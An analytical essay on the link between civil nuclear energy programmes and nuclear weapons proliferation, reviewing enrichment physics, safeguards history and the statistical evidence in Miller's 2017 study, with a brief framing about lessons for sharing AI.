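# Why nuclear energy programmes rarely lead to nuclear weapons, and what that implies for sharing AI

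## What civil nuclear power and nuclear weapons have in common

Nuclear power stations and nuclear weapons both get their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, and the industries that build them share materials, machines and trained people. Governments have therefore feared since the 1940s that countries which learned to make electricity from uranium would go on to make bombs from it, but most have not. Thirty-one countries had working nuclear energy programmes, meaning power reactors in operation or under construction, when the political scientist Nicholas Miller published *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* in 2017. That count leaves out countries with only a small research reactor. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and one of them, Israel, has never had a power reactor.

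The gap between those numbers has drawn interest from outside the nuclear field. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, argued in the magazine Asterisk that the limited spread of the bomb holds lessons for artificial intelligence. Some writers on AI policy propose a similar trade, in which countries get access to the technology in exchange for accepting limits on its dangerous uses. Whether the nuclear record supports such a trade depends on how much a reactor helps a government that wants a bomb, which is determined partly by physics and partly by the rules under which reactors are sold.

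### Fissile material

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of one element that differ slightly in weight. About 99.3% is uranium-238 and 0.7% is uranium-235. When a neutron hits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus usually splits and releases two or three neutrons. If on average at least one of these splits another nucleus, the reaction sustains itself. A reactor holds this chain reaction steady for months, while a bomb needs one that multiplies faster than the exploding metal can fly apart.

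A material is fissile if neutrons of any speed can split it. The two fissile materials that matter most here are uranium-235 and plutonium-239, which occurs in nature only in traces. When a uranium-238 nucleus in a reactor absorbs a neutron without splitting, it turns into plutonium-239 over the following days, so every power reactor fuelled with uranium makes some plutonium, whether or not its owner wants it.

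The most common type of reactor, the light water reactor, uses ordinary water to slow its neutrons and runs on uranium that is around 5% uranium-235. Weapon designers prefer 93%, according to the physicist John Holdren in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026). A nuclear explosive is theoretically possible at about 20%, but it would need so much uranium that it would hardly be practical. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, also uses 20% as the dividing line between low-enriched and high-enriched uranium. Fresh fuel for a light water reactor therefore can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment.

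Used nuclear fuel contains only about 1% plutonium, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Considerations for Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2025). Uranium makes up 95%, and the remaining 4% is fission products, the intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms.

A country that owns only a light water reactor has no usable weapon material. An enrichment plant could turn its fresh fuel into weapon material, and a reprocessing plant could extract the plutonium from its used fuel. Both kinds of plant also have legitimate civil uses, because enrichment plants make reactor fuel and reprocessing plants recycle it.

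### The uranium route

An enrichment plant feeds uranium, as a gas, into centrifuges that spin at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, move towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each centrifuge enriches the gas so little, operators connect hundreds or thousands of them, passing the richer gas forward and the poorer gas back. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for weapons.

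Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, and the cost of an enrichment job is directly proportional to the number of units, as course notes from MIT explain. The calculation starts from what Grasso (2007), in *Nuclear Fuel Enrichment Basilar Concepts*, calls the value function of a material. With x as the share of uranium-235, it is

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Suppose a plant turns F kilograms of feed with share f into P kilograms of product with share p, and leaves T kilograms of waste, known as tails, with share t. No uranium disappears along the way, so T = F − P and F/P = (p − t)/(f − t). The separative work is then

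S = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f)

Holdren assumes natural uranium at 0.7% and tails at 0.3%, so one kilogram of 5% fuel needs 11.75 kilograms of feed and leaves 10.75 kilograms of tails. The values are V(0.05) = 2.650, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.007) = 4.885, so the work S = 2.650 + 10.75 × 5.771 − 11.75 × 4.885 = 7.29 units. By the same calculation, one kilogram of 93% uranium needs 232 kilograms of feed and 202 units of work.

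Now let the country make its weapon-grade uranium out of reactor fuel instead. Each kilogram takes 19.7 kilograms of fuel, and the fuel already embodies 19.7 × 7.29, or about 144 units. The last stage adds only 58. So at the level of ordinary reactor fuel, 71% of the work towards weapon-grade uranium is already done. Holdren reaches the same figure with the online calculator of the enrichment company Urenco, and the formula extends to other starting points:

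| Uranium-235 in the starting material | Kilograms needed for 1 kg at 93% | Work still to do (units) | Share of work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 232 | 202 | 0% |
| 5% (light water reactor fuel) | 19.7 | 58 | 71% |
| 20% (limit of low-enriched) | 4.7 | 20 | 90% |
| 60% | 1.55 | 5.3 | 97% |

Most of the work of enrichment is getting rid of bulk, which is why 5% is closer to 93% than it seems. Of the 232 kilograms of natural uranium, the plant has discarded 212 by the time it reaches 5%, and it has fewer than 19 left to discard on the way to 93%.

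An implosion weapon, the more efficient type, needs about 25 kilograms of 93% enriched uranium. Making that from reactor fuel takes about 490 kilograms of fuel and 1,450 units of work. A large reactor, of 1,000 megawatts, uses about 20,000 kilograms of fuel a year, which takes 146,000 units to make. Holdren gives the output of a modern commercial centrifuge as 50 units a year. At that rate, about 2,900 centrifuges keep the reactor supplied, and 29 centrifuges could enrich one fortieth of its annual fuel to 93% in a year, enough for one weapon.

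These are thermodynamic minimums, so they make the bomb maker's task look somewhat easier than it is. They ignore losses and the need to convert solid oxide fuel back into gas before enriching it further. More important, the 71% helps only a country that can do the other 29%. A government that imports its fuel has paid for the separative work but has no enrichment equipment to continue it.

Iran's enrichment plants were too small to keep a single power station running, but in theory they could have enriched enough uranium for several bombs a year. Holdren cites estimates that before the American strikes of June 2025 their centrifuges could deliver between 60,000 and 100,000 units a year. Iran's one power reactor, at Bushehr, needs around 150,000, and Russia supplies its fuel. The lower estimate would have been enough for about six bombs a year of the simplest design, or about twelve of the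 implosion type. Holdren thinks Iran most likely had several reasons for building the plants, including a weapon option and insurance against a Russian cut-off.

### The plutonium route

The other route, reprocessing, begins with used fuel. In the standard method, called PUREX, workers dissolve the fuel in nitric acid, extract the uranium and plutonium with organic solvents, and convert each to an oxide powder. The chemistry dates from the Second World War, but workers need heavy shielding to carry it out. Holdren judges reprocessing more demanding, more dangerous and harder to hide than enrichment.

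Used fuel from power reactors contains a lot of plutonium. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor discharges about as much fuel as it takes in, 20,000 kilograms a year, and 1% of that is plutonium, it produces 200 kilograms of plutonium a year. American totals give a similar figure. The Congressional Research Service reports that US reactors, with a combined capacity of 97,000 megawatts, add about 2,200 tonnes of used fuel a year. That is nearly 23 tonnes for each 1,000 megawatts, or about 230 kilograms of plutonium at 1%.

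The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a "significant quantity", the measure inspectors use, as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. By that measure, one large reactor discharges between 25 and 28 significant quantities of plutonium a year, contained in its used fuel. For uranium the threshold is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in high-enriched material and 75 kilograms in low-enriched material.

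Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, points out that the significant quantity is a planning figure for inspections and includes an allowance for losses in manufacture. People often mistake it for the least amount that will make a bomb. Moore also notes that the US Department of Energy works with 4 kilograms for plutonium. Counted in units of that size, the reactor's yearly discharge comes to more than 50, twice the number under the official value. Lowering the official value would roughly double how often inspections are required, which helps to explain why governments treat it as a political matter.

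The time needed to turn nuclear material into finished bomb components depends on the material's form, and the glossary gives estimates for this too. The agency estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, such as the powder that comes out of a reprocessing plant, one to three months for plutonium still inside used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. All the estimates assume that the necessary plants already exist and that their operators have tested the processes. Most owners of light water reactors lack a necessary plant, and building it would take up most of the time.

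People disagree about how reassuring this is. Reactors that use graphite or heavy water are better suited to producing plutonium for weapons than light water reactors are. Yet the IAEA classifies plutonium from ordinary power reactors as "direct use" material too, and Henry Sokolski, a veteran critic of nuclear exports, has called light water reactors "nuclear bomb starter kits" (quoted in Miller). Sokolski is right that the used fuel contains plutonium that could be used in a weapon, but the buyer would also need a reprocessing plant to extract it.

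New reactor designs may narrow the gap between civil fuel and weapons-grade uranium. Most developers of advanced reactors want fuel enriched to between 10% and 20%, and the National Academies' *Nonproliferation Implications and Security Risks* (2023) warns that wider use of such fuel could worsen the risk of proliferation. This is because enriching uranium to 20% takes nine tenths of the separative work needed to reach weapons grade, as the table above shows.

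### How the bargain arose

The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, the American government's first study of the question, found that weapons and peaceful atomic power rested on "the same industry and same technology". It proposed putting the dangerous parts of that industry under an international authority, since rival nations could hardly trust one another to run them. The idea had little chance in the early Cold War, and by 1949 the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

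President Eisenhower took a different approach in his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations General Assembly in December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their fissile material to an international agency for peaceful use. In practice, the United States shared reactors, materials and training with dozens of countries through bilateral agreements, partly, as Robichaud notes, to extend its influence. The agency was founded in 1957 as the IAEA, to promote nuclear technology and check that recipients did not misuse it. These checks, called safeguards, consist of accounts of nuclear material, inspections, seals and cameras.

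Civil trade also spread the ability to make weapons, and in 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have it by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was the main response. Governments signed it in 1968, it took effect in 1970, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The National Academies count 191 parties. Five of them (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) may keep nuclear weapons but promise under Article VI to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The others agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and, under Article III, accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy.

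What that right includes has been in dispute ever since. Sokolski (2010), in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, acknowledges that most governments at the time, including those of Iran and the United States, took it to cover enrichment and reprocessing, but he reads the treaty more narrowly. Members must exercise the right in conformity with Articles I and II, which forbid helping others towards the bomb or seeking such help. He argues that, by implication, they must also conform to Article III on safeguards, and that inspectors cannot give timely warning of a diversion from a plant that handles separated plutonium or high-enriched uranium. On this reading, the right would not cover such a plant.

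The agency's own estimate of one to three weeks for separated plutonium compounds gives this some support. His precedent is weaker. Article V offered members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, such as digging canals, and governments let it lapse once the costs of cleaning up became clear. But enrichment continues because light water reactors cannot run without it.

India prompted the next change in 1974 by setting off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive, after promising not to misuse American and Canadian civil aid. That year, exporters drew up a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. They also began the meetings that grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common terms of sale.

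Those terms at first allowed a buyer outside the NPT to accept inspectors at the reactor it had bought and keep them out of a plant it had built itself. In 1978, as Miller recounts, the United States made its own exports conditional on safeguards at every nuclear facility in the buyer's country, whoever had built it. The suppliers' group did not adopt the same rule until 1992, so in the meantime a buyer could look for a seller with looser terms. The best-known exception since then is again India, with which the United States began to negotiate a civil nuclear agreement in 2005. India, Israel and Pakistan still admit inspectors only to particular plants and materials, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

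### Means, motive and cover

Respected figures have long believed that reactors lead to bombs. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had so far resisted making its own atomic weapons once it was physically able to. Victor Gilinsky, a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, called civil programmes "the quickest, cheapest, and least risky route" to the bomb in 1978. Miller sorts the arguments for this view into means, motive and political cover. These arguments lead to different predictions, and understanding how they differ requires knowing the stages into which researchers divide the path to a weapon.

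In the coding Miller uses, a country is *exploring* if its government seriously considers nuclear weapons without taking major steps. It is in *pursuit* once it takes important steps, such as a decision by cabinet-level officials, movement towards building a weapon, or development of technology that has no other use. *Acquisition* means having the weapon. Miller counts pursuit and acquisition as proliferation, but not exploration.

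The argument from means is the simplest. A nuclear energy programme trains physicists and engineers, produces plutonium, and may include an enrichment or reprocessing plant. All this lowers the expected cost of a bomb, so a government might start a weapons programme in response to a provocation that would not justify starting from nothing. The physicist Holdren made this argument in 1983 and wrote of "an irresistible temptation". If it is right, countries with power reactors should start weapons programmes more often than others, and those programmes should succeed more often. Fuel-cycle calculations suggest that the effect should differ greatly between countries. A state that enriches its own fuel does most of the enrichment needed for weapon material, while a state that imports fuel for a light water reactor gets trained staff and used fuel.

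The argument from motive concerns domestic politics. The technology may itself create a demand for weapons, or the programme may build up a bureaucracy that later pushes for the bomb to enlarge its own budget or prestige. Scott Sagan, in a well-known 1990s article on why states build nuclear weapons, named the nuclear energy establishment as one of the groups whose interests a bomb would serve. If so, countries with reactors should be more likely to pursue weapons, though not necessarily more likely to succeed.

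An energy programme can provide cover for a government that has already decided to build a bomb. The government can buy sensitive equipment abroad, say it is for electricity and cite Article IV, which makes it harder for other countries to organise opposition. In the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all sought enrichment or reprocessing technology and gave an energy programme as the public reason. If such cover helps, then among countries already pursuing weapons, those with an energy programme should acquire them more often. It should not lead more countries to pursue weapons, because cover does not make a government want them.

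The conventional view therefore needs two tests. The first compares how often countries with and without power reactors began a weapons programme. The second covers only countries that began one, and compares how often those with and without reactors finished. Timing also matters, because a reactor ordered after a country had decided to build a bomb may have served as cover but cannot have prompted that decision. Miller ran both tests and found no significant link in either.

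### Four things that studies measure

Other researchers have reported, or seem to have reported, the opposite of Miller's result. Much of the disagreement arises because they counted something else.

Miller counts *power reactors*, specifically whether a country had at least one in operation or under construction in a given year. Matthew Fuhrmann, whose work on Atoms for Peace Miller cites as part of the opposing case, counts *civil nuclear cooperation agreements*, in which one state promises another nuclear technology, material or training for peaceful use. Some of these agreements concern power stations, but others cover research reactors or the education of scientists, so a country can sign several without ever generating nuclear power.

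*Sensitive nuclear assistance*, the subject of Matthew Kroenig's research, is much narrower. It means the transfer of enrichment or reprocessing technology, or of bomb designs, none of which come with a light water reactor. Israel is the standard example. From the late 1950s it secretly built a reactor and a reprocessing plant with French help, and it had no nuclear energy programme.

*Latency* is the ability of a country without a nuclear weapon to build one fairly quickly, however it acquired that ability. Many researchers measure latency by a country's enrichment and reprocessing plants. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke used a looser index of a country's resources, which included uranium deposits, nuclear scientists and chemical engineers. A rich industrial state can score highly on such an index without a reactor or foreign aid.

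Studies of agreements, sensitive assistance and latent capacity have each reported a higher likelihood of pursuing or acquiring weapons, and readers can easily mistake these for findings about power stations. Few scholars had tested the effect of power stations directly, and as late as 2011 Sagan listed as an open question whether a civil nuclear industry restrains states or makes weapons easier to get.

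## How often countries with power reactors sought or built weapons

For his two tests, Miller needed to know which countries had sought nuclear weapons and when they began. He took the dates from the political scientist Christopher Way, whose data on the pursuit of weapons cover 1945 to 2009, and matched them with the World Nuclear Association's database of reactors. The database omits old unfinished reactor projects, so he searched other sources and found examples in Austria, Cuba, the Philippines and Poland.

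### The country record

Twenty-eight countries had an energy programme at some point in those years and never pursued nuclear weapons. Several, including Finland, Japan, Cuba, Ukraine and both Germanys, faced serious threats. Romania, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia explored nuclear weapons, but only Romania had an energy programme before it began exploring them.

The figure of 28 is slightly inflated. Seven of these countries inherited their reactors when the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia broke up, and the list also counts Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia themselves. Austria, Cuba, the Philippines and Poland never got a reactor running. That leaves 17 countries that built and ran their own power reactors without pursuing a weapon.

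For the countries that did pursue weapons, Miller starts his list in 1954, when the Soviet Union became the first country to connect a power reactor to the grid. A government that went for the bomb before then could hardly have begun with an energy programme. Seventeen countries pursued weapons between 1954 and 2009:

| When the country began building power reactors | Countries that pursued weapons | Of these, acquired them |
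|---|---|---|
| Before it pursued weapons | Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran, Pakistan | India, Pakistan |
| While it was pursuing them | France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea, Taiwan | France, North Korea, South Africa |
| Not at any time during the pursuit | Australia, China, Egypt, Iraq, Israel, Libya, Syria | China, Israel |

Ten of the seventeen countries therefore had a power reactor running or under construction at some time while they were seeking nuclear weapons. But in five of them the weapons programme came first, so the reactors can't have prompted it.

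Iran's place in the top row is doubtful. Construction of its power reactor at Bushehr started in 1975 but stopped during the Iran-Iraq War, and Iran began its weapons programme during that war, while the energy programme was dormant. Miller, who follows Way's dates, calls the coding of Iran "questionable at best".

By Way's dating, Argentina is the only country that had a power reactor running before it started to pursue weapons. Whether it ever pursued them is disputed. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argued in 2001 that Argentina never wanted the bomb and that the United States wrongly thought it did. There were grounds for suspicion, since Argentina built enrichment and reprocessing plants outside international safeguards over several decades (*The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation "Danger Zone"*, Journal for Peace and Nuclear Disarmament, 2020). Pakistan is the next closest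 case, as its first power reactor started up in December 1972, eleven months after the government launched its weapons programme.

Miller concludes that no country with an operational energy programme has unambiguously gone on to pursue weapons. That is true, but requiring an operational programme is a demanding standard. A country trains engineers and sets up a nuclear bureaucracy while it is still building its first reactor, so the arguments from means and motive could apply years before the reactor produces electricity.

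### Yearly rates

To test whether countries with reactors were more likely than others to seek the bomb, researchers usually count country-years rather than countries, because far more countries had no reactor, and some had one for five years and others for forty. A state that existed from 1954 to 2000 contributes up to 47 country-years. Researchers then calculate the share of country-years in which a country began a weapons programme. Miller stopped at 2000 to make his results comparable with earlier studies. He also paired the reactors a country had in one year with what it did in the next, to reduce the risk of counting reactors built because of a weapons programme.

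He published percentages and numbers of country-years. Multiplying them gives the number of weapons programmes behind each rate, 15 in all, and these counts reproduce both of his p-values. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if reactors made no difference.) The ratios and their rough 95% intervals follow from the same counts:

| Definition of an energy programme | Rate with one | Rate without one | Ratio (95% interval) | p |
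|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor running | 0.17% (1 in 592) | 0.25% (14 in 5,606) | 0.7 (0.1 to 5) | 0.70 |
| Power reactor running or under construction | 0.51% (4 in 780) | 0.20% (11 in 5,418) | 2.5 (0.8 to 8) | 0.10 |

The lower rate for countries with a running reactor is based on a single case, Argentina. A second case would have doubled that rate to 0.34%, making it the higher of the two. The ratio between the rates could be anywhere from 0.1 to 5, which is too wide a range to support any useful conclusion.

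The broader definition gives a ratio of about two and a half, in the direction critics of nuclear power would expect. The interval again includes no effect, but only barely, and its upper end is a very large effect.

The difference between the two rows comes from 188 country-years in which a country had a power reactor under construction and none running. Three weapons programmes began in the years that followed them, a rate of 1.6%, about eight times the rate for countries with no reactors at all. Three events, one of them Iran, are weak evidence for any claim, and the comparison was made after seeing the data. But a reactor that has never run has produced no plutonium, so used fuel can't explain the higher rate. It seems more likely that some governments wanted every kind of nuclear technology at once, so they ordered power stations and considered bombs in the same period.

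### The nine regressions

Countries that build power reactors are richer and more industrialised than those that don't, and rich industrial countries can more easily build bombs. They may also have fewer enemies, or allies with nuclear weapons of their own. To separate the effect of reactors from such differences, Miller used logistic regression, which has the general form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·R + c₁X₁ + c₂X₂ + …

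Here p is the probability that a country starts a weapons programme in the following year, R measures its energy programme, and the X terms are other characteristics the researcher holds constant. If b is positive, reactors are associated with higher odds of starting a weapons programme, and e^b is the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds are higher. The data exclude a country while it has a weapons programme and include it again if it abandons the programme.

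Miller measured R in three ways: whether a country had a reactor running or under construction, whether it had one running, and how many it had running. He estimated three models for each measure, nine in total.

- The simplest contains only elapsed time, with its square and cube, because the chance of starting may rise or fall over the years.
- Another adds a country's economic capacity: income per head, its square, and a yes-or-no measure of industrial capacity based on steel and electricity.
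- The fullest brings in politics: whether the country has a rival, how often it has been in military disputes over the past five years, whether it has a nuclear-armed ally, how open it is to trade, and how democratic it is.

He left out several variables that other researchers use: nuclear cooperation agreements, sensitive assistance, a country's own nuclear resources and specialists, and NPT membership. All of them plausibly matter, but a reactor programme may itself change them. If reactors make weapons more likely by giving a country more nuclear engineers, for example, a model that compares only countries with equal numbers of engineers will show no effect. Leaving these variables out gives the analysis the best chance of finding the effect that the conventional view predicts.

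The coefficient b was negative in seven of the nine models, and Miller could not distinguish it from zero at the 95% level in any of the nine. Both models with positive results used the broadest measure. In the one that controlled only for time, b was 1.0, an odds ratio of about 2.7, with a p-value of 0.09. When he dropped Iran, b fell to 0.76 and the p-value rose to 0.26. When he kept Iran but controlled for economic and industrial capacity, the odds ratio fell to 1.4.

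An odds ratio of 1.4 means 40% higher odds each year. Applied to the 0.20% annual rate for countries without reactors, it would raise the chance of starting a weapons programme over forty years from about 8% to about 11%. In the same model, the odds ratio for industrial capacity was 7.24, so a good part of the raw association between reactors and weapons seems to arise because industrial countries are the ones that attempt either.

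Miller then tested the result by adding the controls one at a time, which produced 24 further models. Reactors were significantly associated with weapons programmes in one of them, and that association disappeared once he included industrial capacity. He also tried two other scholars' lists of weapons programmes, counted exploration instead of pursuit, and used a method designed for rare events. In other checks, he put back some of the omitted variables and accounted for membership of NATO or the Warsaw Pact and for foreign nuclear weapons on a country's soil. None of these checks found a significant effect when controls for capacity were included. However, they mostly re-examine the same few cases, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would.

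### From pursuit to a finished weapon

Miller also tested whether countries that pursued weapons succeeded more often if they had a nuclear energy programme, which bears on the argument from cover. There were only seventeen weapons programmes, too few for regression, so Miller compared success rates. Four of the nine countries with an energy programme got the bomb (44%), as did three of the eight without one (37.5%). The one-sided p-value is 0.58.

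Those figures treat North Korea as a country without an energy programme, although the table above places it among countries that began building reactors during their pursuit of weapons. An international consortium led by the United States started building a light water reactor there in 2002, as part of a deal to freeze North Korea's plutonium production, but stopped the next year. North Korea first tested a weapon in 2006. It had not told the IAEA about its own reactors until 1992, seven years after it joined the NPT, and satellite pictures from the early 2000s showed no power lines running from them. Miller reasonably decided that this was not an electricity programme.

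If North Korea is instead counted as having an energy programme, five of the ten countries with one succeeded (50%), against two of the seven without (28.5%). Miller calls this difference substantial and accepts that it fits the conventional view, but with a p-value of 0.35 it could easily be due to chance. The political scientist Philipp Bleek's codings give success rates of 50% with an energy programme and 60% without, or 55% and 50% if North Korea is moved in the same way. In Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke's codings, countries without energy programmes have the higher success rate wherever North Korea is counted.

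Another weakness, which recoding does not fix, is that Miller recorded whether a country had an energy programme in the last year of its weapons programme, when it either succeeded or gave up. The longer a country kept trying, the more time it had to start building a power station, so some countries are in the group with reactors only because their pursuit lasted a long time. The table above allows a rough correction. Of the five countries whose energy programmes came first, two succeeded (40%). Of the four that started building reactors later, excluding North Korea, two succeeded (50%). Both shares are close to the 37.5% for countries without reactors, so the timing does not seem to matter, as far as anyone can tell from groups this small.

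The groups are so small that the difference would reach the usual threshold of 0.05 in a one-sided test only if six of the nine countries with reactors had succeeded and just one of the eight without them. Having reactors as cover could therefore be a considerable advantage without showing up in this comparison.

### How much fifteen starts can show

The tests of pursuit have the same problem, as Miller acknowledges. Weapons programmes are rare, and so are power reactors, especially in the earlier decades, which makes statistically significant results hard to get. He argues that low statistical power would be a serious worry if the models gave large positive estimates with wide margins of error, but that most of his estimates are small and negative.

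This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that reactors have a large effect, but a test on so few cases could easily miss a real effect. If reactors doubled a country's yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, a simple test would detect it less than a quarter of the time, given 15 starts and reactors present in 13% of country-years. If they tripled the chance, the test would detect it about half the time. Adding control variables makes an effect even harder to detect. The fullest model estimates up to twelve coefficients from at most 15 events, while statisticians often want around ten events for each coefficient.

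One country can also change whether the unadjusted comparison is statistically significant. Miller's list contains five countries whose energy programmes came first, but his percentages imply only four weapons programme starts in countries with reactors. One of the five was evidently not counted, perhaps because it began building a reactor too late to satisfy the one-year gap. If five of the 15 starts had been in countries with reactors, the p-value would have been about 0.03, which would have counted as significant. Without Iran, the result is far from significant. The regressions with controls are less sensitive to a single country, because the controls remove most of the association.

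Selection effects could bias the results in either direction. Suppliers may have refused reactors to the governments most likely to build bombs, which would make reactor owners look safer than they are. Miller found two attempts to do this, one against Libya, which worked, and one against Iran, which did not. Both countries had already started weapons programmes. He adds that refusing reactors went against the whole policy of Atoms for Peace. Countries that chose nuclear power may also have cared less about weapons to begin with, or been more exposed to foreign pressure. His evidence on exposure is mixed, since countries with energy programmes were less open to trade than others and less likely to receive American aid, but more likely to have a nuclear-armed ally. The models control for allies, rivals and military disputes, but not for what governments privately wanted, which no dataset records.

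Bias could also make reactors look more dangerous than they are. A government that already wants a bomb may order a power station as a step towards getting one. The one-year gap excludes such a case only if Way's date for the start of pursuit is when the government actually decided to seek a bomb, and governments rarely announce that decision.

Victor Gilinsky, a former nuclear regulator, objects that the first five nuclear powers are bad evidence about energy programmes, because they got their weapons largely without them and before the NPT made open pursuit illegitimate. Later candidates had to work in secret or behind a civil programme. Miller's analysis starts in 1954, which removes some of the early cases, and he found no significant effect when he reran it for the years after 1968. This only weakly answers the objection, because weapons activity became less common after 1968, and a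 shorter period with fewer starts has even less power to reveal an effect. According to figures by Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt, cited in "Danger Zone", 24 of 58 economically capable states engaged in weapons activity before the NPT opened for signature, and 13 of 83 did so afterwards.

The tests show that energy programmes have not been a common or reliable route to nuclear weapons, but they do not rule out a moderate increase in risk. Miller goes too far when he concludes that the technical advantages and political obstacles of an energy programme add up to "a near-zero effect in the aggregate". His estimates are compatible with no effect, but the interval from 0.8 to 8 is also compatible with a wide range of other effects.

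### The dispute over what the study found

Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* says that states with energy programmes had not been "significantly" more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. His Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), keeps the word "significantly" in its main finding. The journal summary of the article drops it and is a little more confident, saying that such states "are not more likely" to do so. The title of a press release, *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017), is slightly more confident again, and a reader who saw only that title would think the study had measured an effect of zero.

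Some advocates of nuclear power went further. Ben Heard, an Australian campaigner, wrote that embracing nuclear power makes a nation "empirically less likely to embark on a nuclear weapons program", and cited Miller's study as proof. Michael Shellenberger of the pro-nuclear group Environmental Progress has claimed that nuclear energy prevents the spread of weapons. Both point to Korea, where the North has nuclear weapons but only the South has nuclear power stations.

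WISE International, an anti-nuclear organisation that quotes both men, called Heard's claim a lie. The accusation is harsh, but the study does not support the claim. Its negative coefficients can't be distinguished from zero, so they are not evidence of prevention. The unadjusted comparison could not have provided such evidence either. If reactors had no effect, about two of the 15 starts should have fallen in countries with reactors running or under construction, and the chance of seeing none there was about 13%. Even zero starts would therefore have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Korea is also a poor example, because South Korea pursued nuclear weapons in the 1970s and began its energy programme shortly after that pursuit started.

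WISE International also criticises the study itself, less successfully. It asks why Miller would prefer the comparison in which reactors look harmless, which it calls non-significant, to the one in which they look dangerous, which it calls significant. But the second comparison has a p-value of 0.10, which does not meet the usual standard of 0.05, and Miller based his conclusion on regressions that used both definitions and allowed for industrial capacity, not on the more favourable comparison. The organisation has a better case about his wording. He describes one result, with a p-value of 0.09, as "marginally statistically significant" and then says that no model distinguished the effect from zero. Each statement is defensible, but together they leave him open to the charge that he changed his standard for significance.

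It also reports that 59% of the countries that pursued weapons (ten out of seventeen) had an energy programme while they did so. The ten include five that began building reactors only after they had started pursuing weapons. The figure lacks a comparison with countries that did not pursue weapons. WISE International quotes a similar observation by Al Gore, that every proliferation problem he dealt with in the White House was connected to a civil reactor programme. His observation leaves out countries such as Belgium, which he would not have dealt with because their reactors caused no proliferation problem.

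WISE International disputes two of Miller's codings, arguing that Australia and Iraq belong among the countries with energy programmes. John Gorton, Australia's prime minister from 1968 to 1971, pushed for a power reactor and later said that Australia could have used it to make an atomic bomb if it had decided to. Khidhir Hamza, a scientist in Iraq's weapons programme, said that Iraq decided in 1973 to buy a research reactor and a reprocessing plant on the pretext of learning to run nuclear power plants. Neither country began building a power station, so Miller applied his definition correctly. But these cases show that a plan for nuclear power can serve a weapons programme even if no power station follows, which his measure doesn't capture.

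Moving the two countries makes the link between energy programmes and the pursuit of weapons look stronger, but the link to acquisition disappears. As the critics say, the share of pursuers with an energy programme rises from 59% to 71%. Because neither country succeeded, however, the success rate on the main coding falls to four in eleven (36%) with an energy programme and rises to three in six without one.

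WISE International's best point is that one country's nuclear power industry can help another country build weapons. North Korea had no real energy programme, but it modelled its plutonium reactor on Britain's Magnox power reactors and its reprocessing plant on one in Belgium that served the nuclear power industry. Its enrichment technology came from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who had taken the designs from Urenco, a supplier of enriched uranium to power stations. Miller's data count North Korea as a country that built weapons without an energy programme, which is right on his definition. But because he compares countries that have power reactors with countries that don't, his comparison misses any help that one country's industry gives to another's weapons programme, or even counts it in favour of reactors. WISE International thinks there would be fewer nuclear weapons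 if the world had never developed nuclear power, and comparisons between countries can't settle whether that's true.

### Earlier and later studies

Before 2017, few researchers had studied the link between power reactors and weapons, and those who had mostly found a weak association. Miller lists five works that came closest to testing it. They include Man-Sung Yim and Jun Li's 2013 examination of civil nuclear power and proliferation, and Matthew Fuhrmann's 2012 study of the reverse link, which examines why countries build nuclear power plants. Most work of this kind compared two variables at a time, without controls, or treated weapons as a side issue. Matthew Bunn reviewed the cases in 2001 and judged that civil nuclear energy was "by no means the driving force" behind proliferation, but he did not compare countries with reactors to countries without them. Fuhrmann's later book reports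 that countries with nuclear power cooperation agreements were more likely to pursue weapons, but more than twenty countries in his data signed such an agreement and never began to build a power reactor.

Later researchers have mostly studied nuclear technology more broadly, not just power stations. *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation "Danger Zone"* proposes that the risk is greatest at a middling level of nuclear development, because a country below that level can't make a bomb and one above it has passed up so many opportunities that it probably doesn't want one. To test this, the article introduces an index that scores a country's whole fuel cycle from 0 to 10. Enrichment and reprocessing count for up to two points each, and uranium mining, conversion, fuel fabrication, heavy water, research reactors and power reactors for up to one each. A plant scores more if it is larger or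 has run for longer.

Countries scored between 4.4 (South Africa in 1982) and 6.5 (India in 1974 and Pakistan in 1990) when they could first have tested a weapon, and this range is the danger zone. Iraq reached 3.4, Libya 2.4 and Syria 0.8, all below the range, and none of them acquired a weapon. Argentina and Brazil were above it when they joined the NPT, with scores of 7.2 in 1995 and 6.6 in 1998.

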